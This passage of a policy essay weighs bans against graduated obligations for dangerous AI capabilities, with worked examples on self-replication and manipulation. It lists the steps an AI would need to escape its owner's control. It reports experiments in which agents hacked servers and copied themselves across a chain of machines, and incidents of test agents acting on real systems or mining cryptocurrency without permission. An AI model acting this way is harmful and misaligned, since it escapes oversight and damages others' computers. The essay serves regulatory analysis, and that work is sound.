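Anthropic kept the threshold at a factor of two from February to November, then declared that it had met it. The company dropped the lower threshold and settled the meaning of the remaining one while it was getting close to it. The largest change was to the consequence of meeting the threshold. If the old policy had still applied in November, Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place, use its escape clause or pause.

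Anthropic's defenders can reasonably say that the declaration supports its argument about incentives. In February, when reaching a threshold brought heavier obligations, the company found that it hadn't reached even the lower threshold. Once the obligations were lighter, it declared that it had reached the higher one, before it had proof. But its models also improved a great deal in those nine months, so we can't tell from this one case which explanation is right. If the incentive is as strong as Anthropic says, that is a reason to have someone else decide whether a threshold has been reached.

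A legislator who wants a stop condition to hold should therefore put the threshold and the consequence in the law, where a company can't revise them, and give an outside assessor access to the evidence. The law should also specify who bears the burden of proof. With estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, nobody could have proved in October whether Anthropic had passed a factor of two, including Anthropic itself. A rule that required the regulator to prove a crossing would probably have let development continue, while one that required the developer to show it was safely below the threshold would have stopped it. The second rule will sometimes halt harmless work, so it suits thresholds where crossing would be much worse than a delay.

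## Deciding between a ban and graduated obligations

Few capabilities satisfy all four premises of the case for a ban: the harm is irreversible, people lose little by giving the capability up, officials can define a clear line and check whether developers have crossed it, and a ban is harder to bargain down than a graduated obligation.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Most safety law relies on correcting failures after they happen. A manufacturer can recall cars with faulty brakes, compensate the victims and design better brakes, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to limit the damage from misuse or punish it afterwards, because by then the authorities know what someone did. They would restrict a capability when such measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to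 do it. Their example is nuclear weapons, which governments try to stop from spreading because defending against them is difficult and retaliating risks escalation.

Creating a dangerous AI model may be irreversible even before the model causes any harm, because inspectors can't be sure that the developer has deleted every copy. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), containing the model once it exists would require controlling all the hardware that could run it, which is much harder than restricting training. A government that lets such a model exist may therefore lose the option of banning it later.

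However, this premise concerns how bad a harm would be, not how likely it is, and almost any powerful technology could contribute to some catastrophe. *The Closing Window* extends the case for restraint to weaker systems that can speed up AI development, as some of today's leading models already do. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example to patients who die waiting for a drug that a banned model would have helped find.

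Supporters of a ban can reply that wrongly banning a capability is much easier to correct than wrongly allowing it, because a legislature can repeal a ban but can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied. This is a good reason to accept weaker evidence than usual, though there still has to be some evidence that the harm is plausible.

### What people would lose

Campaigners often say a ban would sacrifice little of value. In CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, the data scientist Gabriel Wang describes red lines as a way to prevent catastrophic misuse while progress continues. The campaigners' claim is believable for some capabilities. Anderljung and Hazell, for example, cite the nudification app DeepNude as something we should simply prefer not to exist.

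For most capabilities, though, nobody knows in advance what would be lost by banning them. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). One researcher at a leading AI company thought that a milestone such as automated AI research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal" once reached. In that case, a ban would have blocked useful progress with no safety benefit.

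A rough estimate may still be enough to decide. Anderljung and Hazell propose comparing the harm a restriction prevents with the benefit it destroys. If the restriction completely blocks whatever it catches, their formula comes to:

(total harm from misuse ÷ total value of legitimate use) × (share of misuse caught ÷ share of legitimate use caught)

A restriction is justified if the ratio of the harm it prevents to the legitimate value it blocks is above 1. An OpenAI classifier for AI-written text caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a filter against misuse were equally accurate. If one use in 10,000 is a misuse, and it does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, total harm is a tenth of total value. The ratio is then 0.1 × 26/9, or about 0.3, so the filter blocks more than three times as much value as the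 harm it prevents. If each misuse instead does a million times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the ratio is about 290, which favours the filter.

An absolute ban that everyone obeys stops all misuse and all legitimate use. The second factor is then 1, so only the first matters. A legislator who knows that the harm would be enormous can therefore accept a large and poorly measured loss of benefits. If the harm is moderate, the size of that loss could decide the question, so the legislator needs a much better estimate of it to justify a ban.

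### Stating the line: rules and standards

A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) explains that lawmakers settle a rule's content before people act, while a court or an official settles a standard's content afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and to judge, because each driver and court has to decide what "reasonable" means. People are also more likely to do what the law intends when they can easily find out what it requires.

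Both bans and duties can be written as rules or as standards. A ban on "unacceptable manipulation" would be a standard, while New York's duty to report a critical incident within 72 hours is a rule. But bans need a rule's precision more than duties do. A company unsure how much testing a duty requires can do extra, but one unsure whether a ban covers its product has to withdraw the product or risk breaking the law. Under a standard, a court may also define what is banned only after the event, which is too late to prevent irreversible harm.

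Kaplow's analysis suggests that rules make most sense when many people face the same decision, because lawmakers draft a rule once, while people must interpret a standard every time they apply it. Millions of people use AI systems, which favours clear rules about use. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, and a regulator can discuss a standard with each of them.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles for frontier AI developers, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators would oversee compliance closely, build expertise and add specific rules as good practice emerged. In their view, a requirement should be highly specific only if lawmakers understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. They mention a list of forbidden capabilities as one option for a more rule-based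 system, but they didn't think the conditions for such a system existed in 2024.

The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised the deeper problem that a line tends to match the danger less closely as it becomes more precise. Suppose a law forbids any model that scores above 80% on a particular hacking test. A developer could train its model to score 79%, or the test could stop reflecting what real attackers do. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen as an example of a company gaming precise rules, because its diesel cars limited their emissions properly only during official tests.

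There are two partial answers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends identifying behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the gap between them. A legislator could ban only what is definitely unacceptable and apply graduated obligations in the gap. The other is to publish the rule but not the test. Anderljung and Hazell compare this to speed cameras, which are much less effective when drivers know where the cameras are. Neither answer helps if testers can't agree on even one clear case of the forbidden capability, and a legislator then isn't ready to write a ban.

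### Why "no gas" held

The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use gas on each other, although they had little chance to negotiate. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) considers other limits they might have agreed on, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning. Some of these might have been fairer. But "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances, and each side could only guess which limit the other had in mind. "No gas" was almost the only limit that both could identify without discussion.

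Schelling concludes that tacit agreements need terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, not just in degree. Such limits are also easier to keep, because both sides know that if they break one, they may not find another in time. In *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. If an army may use ten, it is hard to say why it may not use eleven or a hundred.

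A duty that comes in degrees leaves room to bargain over the required level, which an outright ban doesn't have. Suppose a regulator requires a model to refuse 99% of dangerous requests, and a company whose model refuses 98.5% asks for an exception because a rival is about to release its own. The difference is small and a delay would be expensive, so the regulator agrees. The next company then asks for 98%.

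But Schelling was explaining restraint between enemies who could punish each other. He writes in *Arms and Influence* that the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which outlawed gas in war, doesn't by itself explain why nobody used gas. The protocol gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose, and each had reason to fear the other's gas. A regulator and a company, by contrast, can meet every week and write rules as detailed as they like.

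A second problem is that many AI capabilities, such as hacking, have no clear point at which they are absent, so a ban has to specify how much is too much. Setting that limit raises the "some gas" problem again, even if the law calls it a ban.

Schelling thought his point applied beyond enemies who don't communicate. Having too many possible compromises also hampers open negotiations, which is why he says a standard contract helps in marriage and real estate. His argument is strongest for a treaty between rival governments that can't see into each other's laboratories, and for capabilities where the forbidden act differs in kind from the permitted ones. It gives much less support to a national ban on something that varies by degree.

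Schelling accepts that the only line both sides can recognise may be unfair to one of them, or a needless nuisance to both. A drafter who wants a line to hold may still have to refuse some reasonable exceptions, because each one granted makes the next harder to refuse.

### The case for graduated obligations

A good argument for graduated obligations is that dangerous and useful abilities often come together. In 2021, two researchers altered MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Anderljung and Hazell report that the altered program ran for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook and produced a list of over 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A drug-design program has to predict toxicity to avoid it, so banning this ability could make medicines less safe.

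A supporter of a ban can also cite this example, since a program kept on the market for its benefits remains dangerous. Anderljung and Hazell propose controlling access. Drug designers would use the program through an online service that withholds highly toxic results, keeps a log and lets approved researchers see more. This would stop many people from getting the toxic results, but not someone who could build a similar program. The two researchers in the example had used publicly available software and data, which would also make a ban hard to enforce.

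Definitions also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of early regulations that decided which language models to cover by the computing power used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. Developers have since made models much more capable through later stages, so this figure has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Duties that start at a computing threshold have the same problem as bans, but the consequences are usually milder. An outdated threshold for a duty imposes unnecessary paperwork or misses a model that needed testing, while an outdated ban can outlaw a harmless product.

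Regulators can also usually revise guidance faster than a legislature can amend a statute. American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules, which many people found too burdensome and which did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. The regulator moved towards broader principles from the 1990s, according to Schuett and colleagues. This history counts against detailed rules more than against bans in general, because a ban defined by purpose can also last for decades.

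Bans could also lead developers to hide their work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to keep more of their most advanced coding and research models for internal use. They mainly cited competitive advantage and scarce computing power, so this could happen without any ban. A ban on release would add to the incentive to keep models internal, and a ban on possession would give developers a reason to hide that a model existed. Five of the researchers clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked.

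Burdensome duties can also encourage concealment, as Anthropic argued about its old policy. Legislators can reduce this problem under either system by requiring tests on a fixed schedule and punishing developers more severely for hiding a dangerous capability than for discovering one.

Finally, defenders may need the capability, as they do when they search their own software for flaws. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that if flawless code is possible, defenders who put in enough effort could eventually become invulnerable. Defence is less promising against toxins, since an attacker can choose among countless targets and the victims can't install an update. The usual solution is to give defenders permits. This works when there are few of them, as with laboratories that develop antidotes to nerve agents, but it works badly for software, because every hospital and shop with a server has something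 to defend.

### Whether duties survive competition

The most serious objection to graduated obligations is that companies don't keep to them under competitive pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls many of the measures in company safety frameworks "if-then commitments", but the action a company commits to is often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks described pausing with phrases such as "may consider".

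A threshold can also depend on what rivals do. Meta's threshold at the time applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so two companies with equally dangerous models could each say theirs wasn't unique. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a wider habit of measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes competitors' models, it rises with every release. Ten companies could then each add very little marginal risk while the total risk grew a great deal.

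*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) expects competitive pressure to undermine even perfectly worded company thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complains instead that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Both points are probably right about voluntary promises, and both support a law that binds every competitor. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calls for common minimum thresholds for this reason, and accepts that they need an enforcement mechanism to make the consequences credible.

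So this evidence supports laws over promises more strongly than it supports bans over duties. Competition also weakens bans, since New York's ban on deploying dangerous models was dropped in negotiation before it took effect. The narrower advantage of a ban is that, once it is law, a government usually has to repeal it or announce an exception to weaken it, and opponents can object, whereas a duty can weaken through a series of generous assessments that only the company and the regulator see.

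### A comparison in numbers

Suppose a capability has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so removing a hundredth of the risk is worth $1 billion a year. If a ban gives up $5 billion a year more in benefits than graduated duties do, it has to remove at least 5 percentage points more of the risk to be as good a choice. For example, if the duties remove 60% of the risk, the ban must remove at least 65%.

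All these figures are invented to illustrate the method. The amounts in the table are in billions of dollars a year.

| Policy | Risk removed | Expected loss remaining | Benefits forgone | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Graduated duties | 60% | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Ban that everyone obeys | 80% | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ban that misses 30% of the risk | 56% | 44 | 10 | 54 |

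The ban is clearly better if everyone obeys it. The last row assumes that developers responsible for 30% of the risk move abroad or work in secret, and that the ban has no effect on them. The ban then removes only 56% of the risk instead of 80%, which makes the duties the better choice. The duties become better once just under 19% of the risk escapes the ban. If the evaders' customers kept their share of the benefits, the total cost of the ban with 30% evasion would fall to $51 billion, which is still more than the duties cost.

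If competition weakened the duties, so that they removed 50% of the risk instead of 60%, their total cost would rise to $55 billion, and even a ban weakened by evasion would be slightly better. With these figures, the choice depends less on the benefits lost under a ban than on whether evasion would weaken the ban more than competition would weaken the duties.

The calculation also requires the yearly probability of disaster, which nobody knows. The ban that everyone obeys removes 20 percentage points more of the risk than the duties, so it is worth its extra $5 billion only if that probability is above 0.25%, or 1 in 400. At 1 in 4,000, the duties are better. Nuclear regulators can use such probabilities, and in Britain they treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier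 AI Risk Management*. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of risk estimates. A legislator would have to guess the probability, and the result would be only as reliable as that guess.

The average loss of $100 billion a year is also misleading, because the loss is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $10 trillion in the remaining one. A country may sensibly pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

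Comparing expected losses doesn't work if the harm has no upper limit, as some people believe is true of human extinction. Any reduction in the risk, however small, would then justify any sacrifice. Opponents of a ban could reply that it might let a less careful country take the lead, and so carry its own small chance of extinction. Both options would then have an infinite expected loss, and the calculation couldn't show which is better. It is still useful for finding the assumption that decides the result, such as the rate of evasion, so that people can debate that assumption.

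### Sorting a capability

A drafter can sort most capabilities with five questions, taken in order.

1. Could punishment, repair or compensation deal adequately with the harm after it happens? If so, use graduated duties and existing law.
2. Can testers recognise a clear case of the forbidden thing? If not, use graduated duties with a stop condition, and pay for research on better tests.
3. Would a ban push more of the risk out of reach than it removes beyond what duties could? If so, keep the duties until enforcement improves.
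4. Can people do without the capability, apart from a few who could hold permits? If so, ban it.
5. If they can't, do safeguards exist that reliably prevent the forbidden result and leave the useful ability intact? If so, ban it with a safeguards condition. If not, ban it outright only where a single failure would be intolerable, and otherwise use graduated duties with a stop condition.

The EU's treatment of sexual deepfakes fits this scheme fairly well. Victims can't get the images back once they have spread, and an inspector can recognise such images. Nobody needs an app built to make them without consent, so the fourth question leads to a ban on those apps. General image generators go on to the fifth question because many people need them, and they are allowed on condition that they have safeguards.

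Hacking ability is harder to classify. Companies can restore their files after most break-ins, but nobody can undo a death caused by an attack that shuts down hospital equipment during surgery, so the first question doesn't settle whether to ban it. The third might, because many governments want the ability and would be reluctant to enforce a ban. Even an enforced ban would need permits for defenders, but too many defenders need the ability for permits to work, and no safeguard can reliably tell a defender from an attacker. Unless a single failure would be intolerable, the drafter should choose graduated duties with a stop condition, and reconsider if models become able to cause damage that nobody can repair.

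## Worked example: autonomous self-replication

AI models are files, and people copy them all the time. A company that opens a second data centre copies its models there, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model makes another copy. In self-replication, the AI system does the copying itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as including the weights, the agent's code and the software it needs to run.

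To keep spreading outside its owner's control, a system would have to do five things:

1. obtain computing power, by renting it or breaking into someone's machine
2. copy its weights and the program that lets it act as an agent
3. get the copy running
4. pay for the servers, unless it steals them
5. persist when people restart, repair or clean the machines.

An agent that starts twelve others to search a large body of code does something much more ordinary. The helpers are usually new sessions of a model that the provider already runs, and the provider can end them all. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, uses the term "replicant" for any agent created by another agent, even a helper with a different job. That scope is sensible for a register, but a ban that broad would outlaw many coding assistants.

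Self-improvement is also separate from self-replication. A system could train a better successor without sending it anywhere, or copy itself many times and might never become more capable.

### From one machine to a network

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had crossed the red line on self-replication. They connected each model to an agent program and told it to replicate. Meta's model produced a separate, running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%. But there were few trials, and the task was about 30 steps of routine command-line work on a computer the agent could already use. The models didn't have to obtain or pay for a machine.

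The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, covered more of the process but did not test it from start to finish. Black, Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how a model might obtain resources, get hold of model weights, install the model elsewhere and persist there. They tested five leading models and found that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many components. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families.

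A model can pass each step of replication separately much more easily than it can complete them all in a row. If replication took four steps and a model managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). This matters when interpreting the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which success on the institute's replication tests rises from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests used simplified tasks, and the institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

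*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed both studies. It counted the Fudan result as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, so it rated the capability "speculative". The review covers models up to mid-2025, and later experiments have made that rating out of date.

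The clearest advance came in May 2026 from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model there and get it answering questions. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 33% between August 2025 and March 2026, and Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, also reached 33%. These rates exclude refusals, and counting refusals as failures lowers the newest OpenAI model's rate to 15%.

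The researchers also tested whether copies could copy themselves. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States and installed itself there, that copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the next copy reached one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers then stopped the experiment, so it shows that copies can make further copies but not how long they would last. Each server also had one easily exploited flaw and no further defences.

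A self-replicating agent can spread even if most of its attempts to copy itself fail. Each copy needs to make more than one working copy, on average, before somebody removes it. At a 33% success rate, that takes about three attempts per copy, and at 6% about 17. An agent that works day and night on stolen machines can make 17 attempts, provided it can find enough servers as weak as the ones in the experiment.

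Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested spread over a longer period. They released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, into a sealed network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. An open-weight model chose its attacks. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, about 62% of the network, and reached up to seven generations. But only machines with suitable chips received the model. The others ran the worm's program and sent requests to a machine that had the model, so many of the copies weren't complete replicas.

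In October, Anthropic researchers studied whether AI models could copy themselves onto cheap household devices. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

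They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling over days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. If the number doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one device would become about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two months.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, said on X that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. According to Nolan, he objected that the testing software launched the programs, the researchers told them to spread, and the target machines required no login. The missing login is a serious weakness in that experiment, but the agents in the two earlier experiments had to break in. The instruction to spread matters only if the worry is a system that replicates on its own initiative, because a criminal would give the same instruction.

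There is some evidence about initiative. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which over half the models tested tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of computers. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes an experimental agent that, according to researchers linked to Alibaba, left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining is one way a system could pay for servers. None of these experiments shows a system doing all five things while people try to stop it.

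Companies have loosened their rules on self-replication even as models have done better on tests of it. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic at first required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate, then reduced replication to a "checkpoint" in 2024, and dropped it from its safeguard thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer holds up releases. Legislators therefore can't count on companies' own stop conditions to cover self-replication.

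### Three possible entries

A drafter could write the entry in at least three ways.

- **Capability ban:** No AI system may be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- **Behaviour ban:** No AI system may install itself, part of itself or another AI model on a computer unless the system's operator and the computer's owner have authorised it in advance.
- **Release ban with a safeguards condition:** No one may release a system that can foreseeably replicate without authorisation, unless it cannot read its own weights, it needs approval to rent servers or spend money, and its provider logs every copy and can shut them all down.

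The capability ban uses the Beijing statement's wording but omits the words on self-improvement. The behaviour ban is longer because of what happened in the experiments. It mentions "another AI model" because Claude and GPT, which had no access to their own weights, installed a Qwen model instead. The Beijing text covers new systems only if they have "similar or greater abilities", so it might not cover a strong model that spread a weaker one. "Part of itself" covers a model split across several machines, as when Anthropic's researchers ran one across 15 Android TV boxes. Both the computer's owner and the operator must agree, because otherwise a criminal could authorise his own worm.

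| Case | Capability ban | Behaviour ban | Release ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service that adds copies of its agent at busy times | Unlawful if the agent needs no help | Lawful within the approved limits | Lawful with the safeguards |
| Safety test in a sealed network | Unlawful if the model succeeds | Lawful unless a copy gets out | Not covered |
| Open-weight model running on stolen machines | Developer in breach from the start | Whoever runs it is in breach | Developer in breach if it published the weights |

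Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers and manage its servers. On a busy Friday, the agent starts 30 more copies of itself on machines the shop rents. The capability ban forbids this system even when it isn't copying itself, because it can do so without help. To comply, the shop would have to make an engineer press a button for each copy, which would add delay but little safety.

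Under the behaviour ban, the shop can approve in advance up to 50 copies on its rented servers. A fifty-first copy, or any copy on a machine the shop doesn't rent, would breach the ban. *Law at the Speed of AI* recommends such advance approval because agents replicate too quickly for anyone to judge each copy. It also proposes that other software refuse to deal with an agent's unregistered copies, which would make unauthorised copies less useful.

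Participants in The Future Society's December 2025 roundtable in London discussed a stricter option: denying advanced models access to their own hosting hardware and to large financial or cloud services. That would make it harder for a system to rent or pay for servers, but it would also end the shop's arrangement. Participants pointed out that a capable model might get around the restriction by persuading a person to act for it.

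**The safety test.** The capability ban would need an exemption for tests, like any ban that takes effect before release. The test result would still depend on how the tester ran the model. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations underestimated small models because the surrounding agent program gave them too little information. Whether the same weights were lawful could therefore depend on the agent program, and a developer that published the weights could not control which program people used.

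The behaviour ban allows the test as long as the copies stay on machines whose owner has agreed. If a copy gets out, the tester is in breach, even if the tester meant no harm. This gives testers a strong reason to check their containment before they start, though it may seem harsh. The release ban doesn't apply to the test, so it also wouldn't cover an escaped copy of an unreleased model.

Suppose a criminal takes an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and lets it spread across other people's computers. The model is already public, so he only has to break into the computers. The behaviour ban makes this illegal, but existing laws against hacking and malware already do that, and the difficulty is finding him.

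The release ban applies earlier, to the developer that published the weights. A developer can't log or shut down copies on strangers' computers, so it could hardly ever lawfully publish the weights of a model that can foreseeably replicate. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), open-weight models are roughly 3 to 12 months behind the leading ones on common benchmarks, and people can remove their safeguards fairly easily. If replication follows the same pattern, an open-weight model should match Opus 4.6's ability to replicate by February 2027. A release ban would then block nearly all new capable open-weight models, though Qwen3.6-27B is already public.

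If someone instead steals the weights of a model that its developer kept private, the release ban doesn't apply, because the developer released nothing. A separate duty to protect the weights would have to cover the theft.

### Liability when nobody gave the order

A court can punish a person who tells a system to replicate, but if the system replicates while pursuing some other goal, perhaps no one intended it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that different people may design, own and operate different parts of an agent without any of them directly determining what it does.

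Two incidents from 2026 show how this could happen. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. The test environment was actually online because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. If Claude had installed a copy of a model on one of those systems, Anthropic and its partner could each have blamed the other. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, staff investigated unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents in one of the institute's own tests had been acting against real people and organisations. A government agency could therefore be the first to violate a behaviour ban on replication.

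The simplest solution is to name the liable party in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests that the rules for an agent name a responsible person or company, which would be liable for anything done by an unregistered copy. In the Anthropic case, the test contract would have had to name either Anthropic or its partner.

The drafter also has to choose between liability for carelessness and strict liability, which applies even to someone who took every reasonable precaution. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) considers an "Orphan AI" that has broken away from the company that created it. The company might not have been able to foresee or prevent the break, so a victim who had to prove carelessness could lose, but strict liability could still make the company pay.

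Strict liability suits the operator of a running system, who decides where the system runs and what it can reach. It is harder to justify against a developer whose weights were stolen, or one who published weights that somebody else turned into a worm years later. It seems fairer to hold these developers liable only if they fell below a stated standard of security or testing. Neither rule helps victims much if the liable company has gone bankrupt and the copies are still running, so a regulator might require insurance from operators whose agents have access to many machines.

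### Self-improvement

The Beijing line also covers self-improvement, which is harder to turn into a rule. Replication has a visible sign, a model running where it shouldn't be. Self-improvement is a matter of how much of the work people still do, because AI developers already use models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicting that AI systems could soon "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors on their own". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that critics doubted this, and that Anthropic wants developers to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case it happens.

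Some participants in The Future Society's roundtable favoured an outright ban on models that update their own weights in real time. Such a ban would be fairly clear, but unless it were limited to advanced models, it would also cover a spam filter that learns from each message marked as junk. It would not cover the main route to self-improvement, in which a model trains a separate successor. Other participants thought that any limit on AI's share of the work would be arbitrary, because the process is continuous and has already begun.

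A drafter could copy the behaviour ban and forbid any AI system from starting to train itself or a successor unless a named person has approved the run. An inspector could check this from training logs and signatures. But if AI designed the experiment, wrote the code and assessed the results, a manager who understood none of it could still sign. The approval requirement would usefully prevent secret training runs, but it wouldn't slow self-improvement. Graduated obligations with a stop condition are better for controlling the pace, even though Anthropic and METR had trouble measuring a factor of two.

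### The best entry for a list

For replication, the behaviour ban is the best of the three entries, and it should be absolute. It passes the tests for a ban fairly easily. Once a system has spread, it may be impossible to find every copy. Testers can recognise an unauthorised copy. Businesses would lose almost nothing, since they could still authorise as many copies as they need on their own machines. Developers would have little reason to move abroad to avoid the ban, because they don't want their models to escape either.

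A second rule, the safeguards condition, should apply to systems that developers run or offer as a service, including unreleased models they use internally.

Applying the safeguards condition to published weights would probably end the release of strong open-weight models. The experiments don't yet justify that, because their targets were deliberately weak and undefended. Until there is better evidence, developers should have to test a model's ability to replicate before publishing it, including with its safeguards removed, and delay publication if it spreads through a network with ordinary defences. A regulator should set the level at which this stop condition applies.

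The behaviour ban imposes so little burden that it would be worth having even if no system ever escaped, so the case for it doesn't depend much on forecasts. The rule for published weights depends on how a replicator would fare against real defenders. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to responsibly run realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities, and for replication the fully realistic test would be to release a replicator. Regulators will have to set the level from simulations and incidents, and should expect to revise it. The behaviour ban also won't stop a criminal with a model that is already public, so better security on cheap devices may prevent more harm than any wording of the rules.

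## Worked example: manipulation

Unlike self-replication, which leaves a copy on a machine, manipulation leaves only a person who has changed their mind, and people often do that for good reasons. A drafter therefore has to distinguish manipulation from similar but lawful kinds of influence before banning any of it.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), uses "persuasion" as the broad category for any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion instead forcibly restricts someone's options.

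The line between persuasion and manipulation is blurred in practice. Suppose a stop-smoking assistant shows a smoker a photograph of a diseased lung. The picture is accurate and relevant, but it works mainly through fear. Showing it is probably fair persuasion if the assistant also gives the real odds and lets him think it over. It is much closer to manipulation if the assistant waits to show it until the night he has a frightening cough, then tells him to buy a treatment within the hour.

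Deception is hard to identify when every word is true. A hotel's booking assistant might tell a guest that only one room is left at this price, when thirty identical rooms are available for a euro more. The guest concludes that the hotel is nearly full. If the hotel meant him to think so, it deceived him.

Coercion can overlap with both. A companion app might warn a user that it will delete two years of conversations unless he renews his subscription by midnight. He understands the choice, so the threat looks like coercion. But if the company never deletes anything, the threat is a deception, and he has no way of knowing whether it is real.

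Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always wrongs the person manipulated, whatever the result, but the EU bans it only when the result is bad enough.

### What the EU bans

Under Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, an authority has to prove five elements about a system that somebody has supplied or used. The examples come from the European Commission's guidelines. Each illustrates only one element, so the practice it describes isn't necessarily illegal.

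| Element | What the authority must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | A chatbot imitates a relative's voice |
| Purpose or effect | The technique aims to distort behaviour, or does so anyway | A chatbot learns manipulative habits from its training data |
| Distorted behaviour | People decide something they otherwise wouldn't have | Hidden cues push shoppers into a purchase |
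| Impaired decision | The technique appreciably reduces their ability to make an informed choice | Software secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers dearer products when they are likeliest to buy |
| Significant harm | Serious physical, psychological or financial harm results or is reasonably likely | A chatbot encourages self-harm |

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the authority also needs a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Commission discusses this link separately from its list of conditions.

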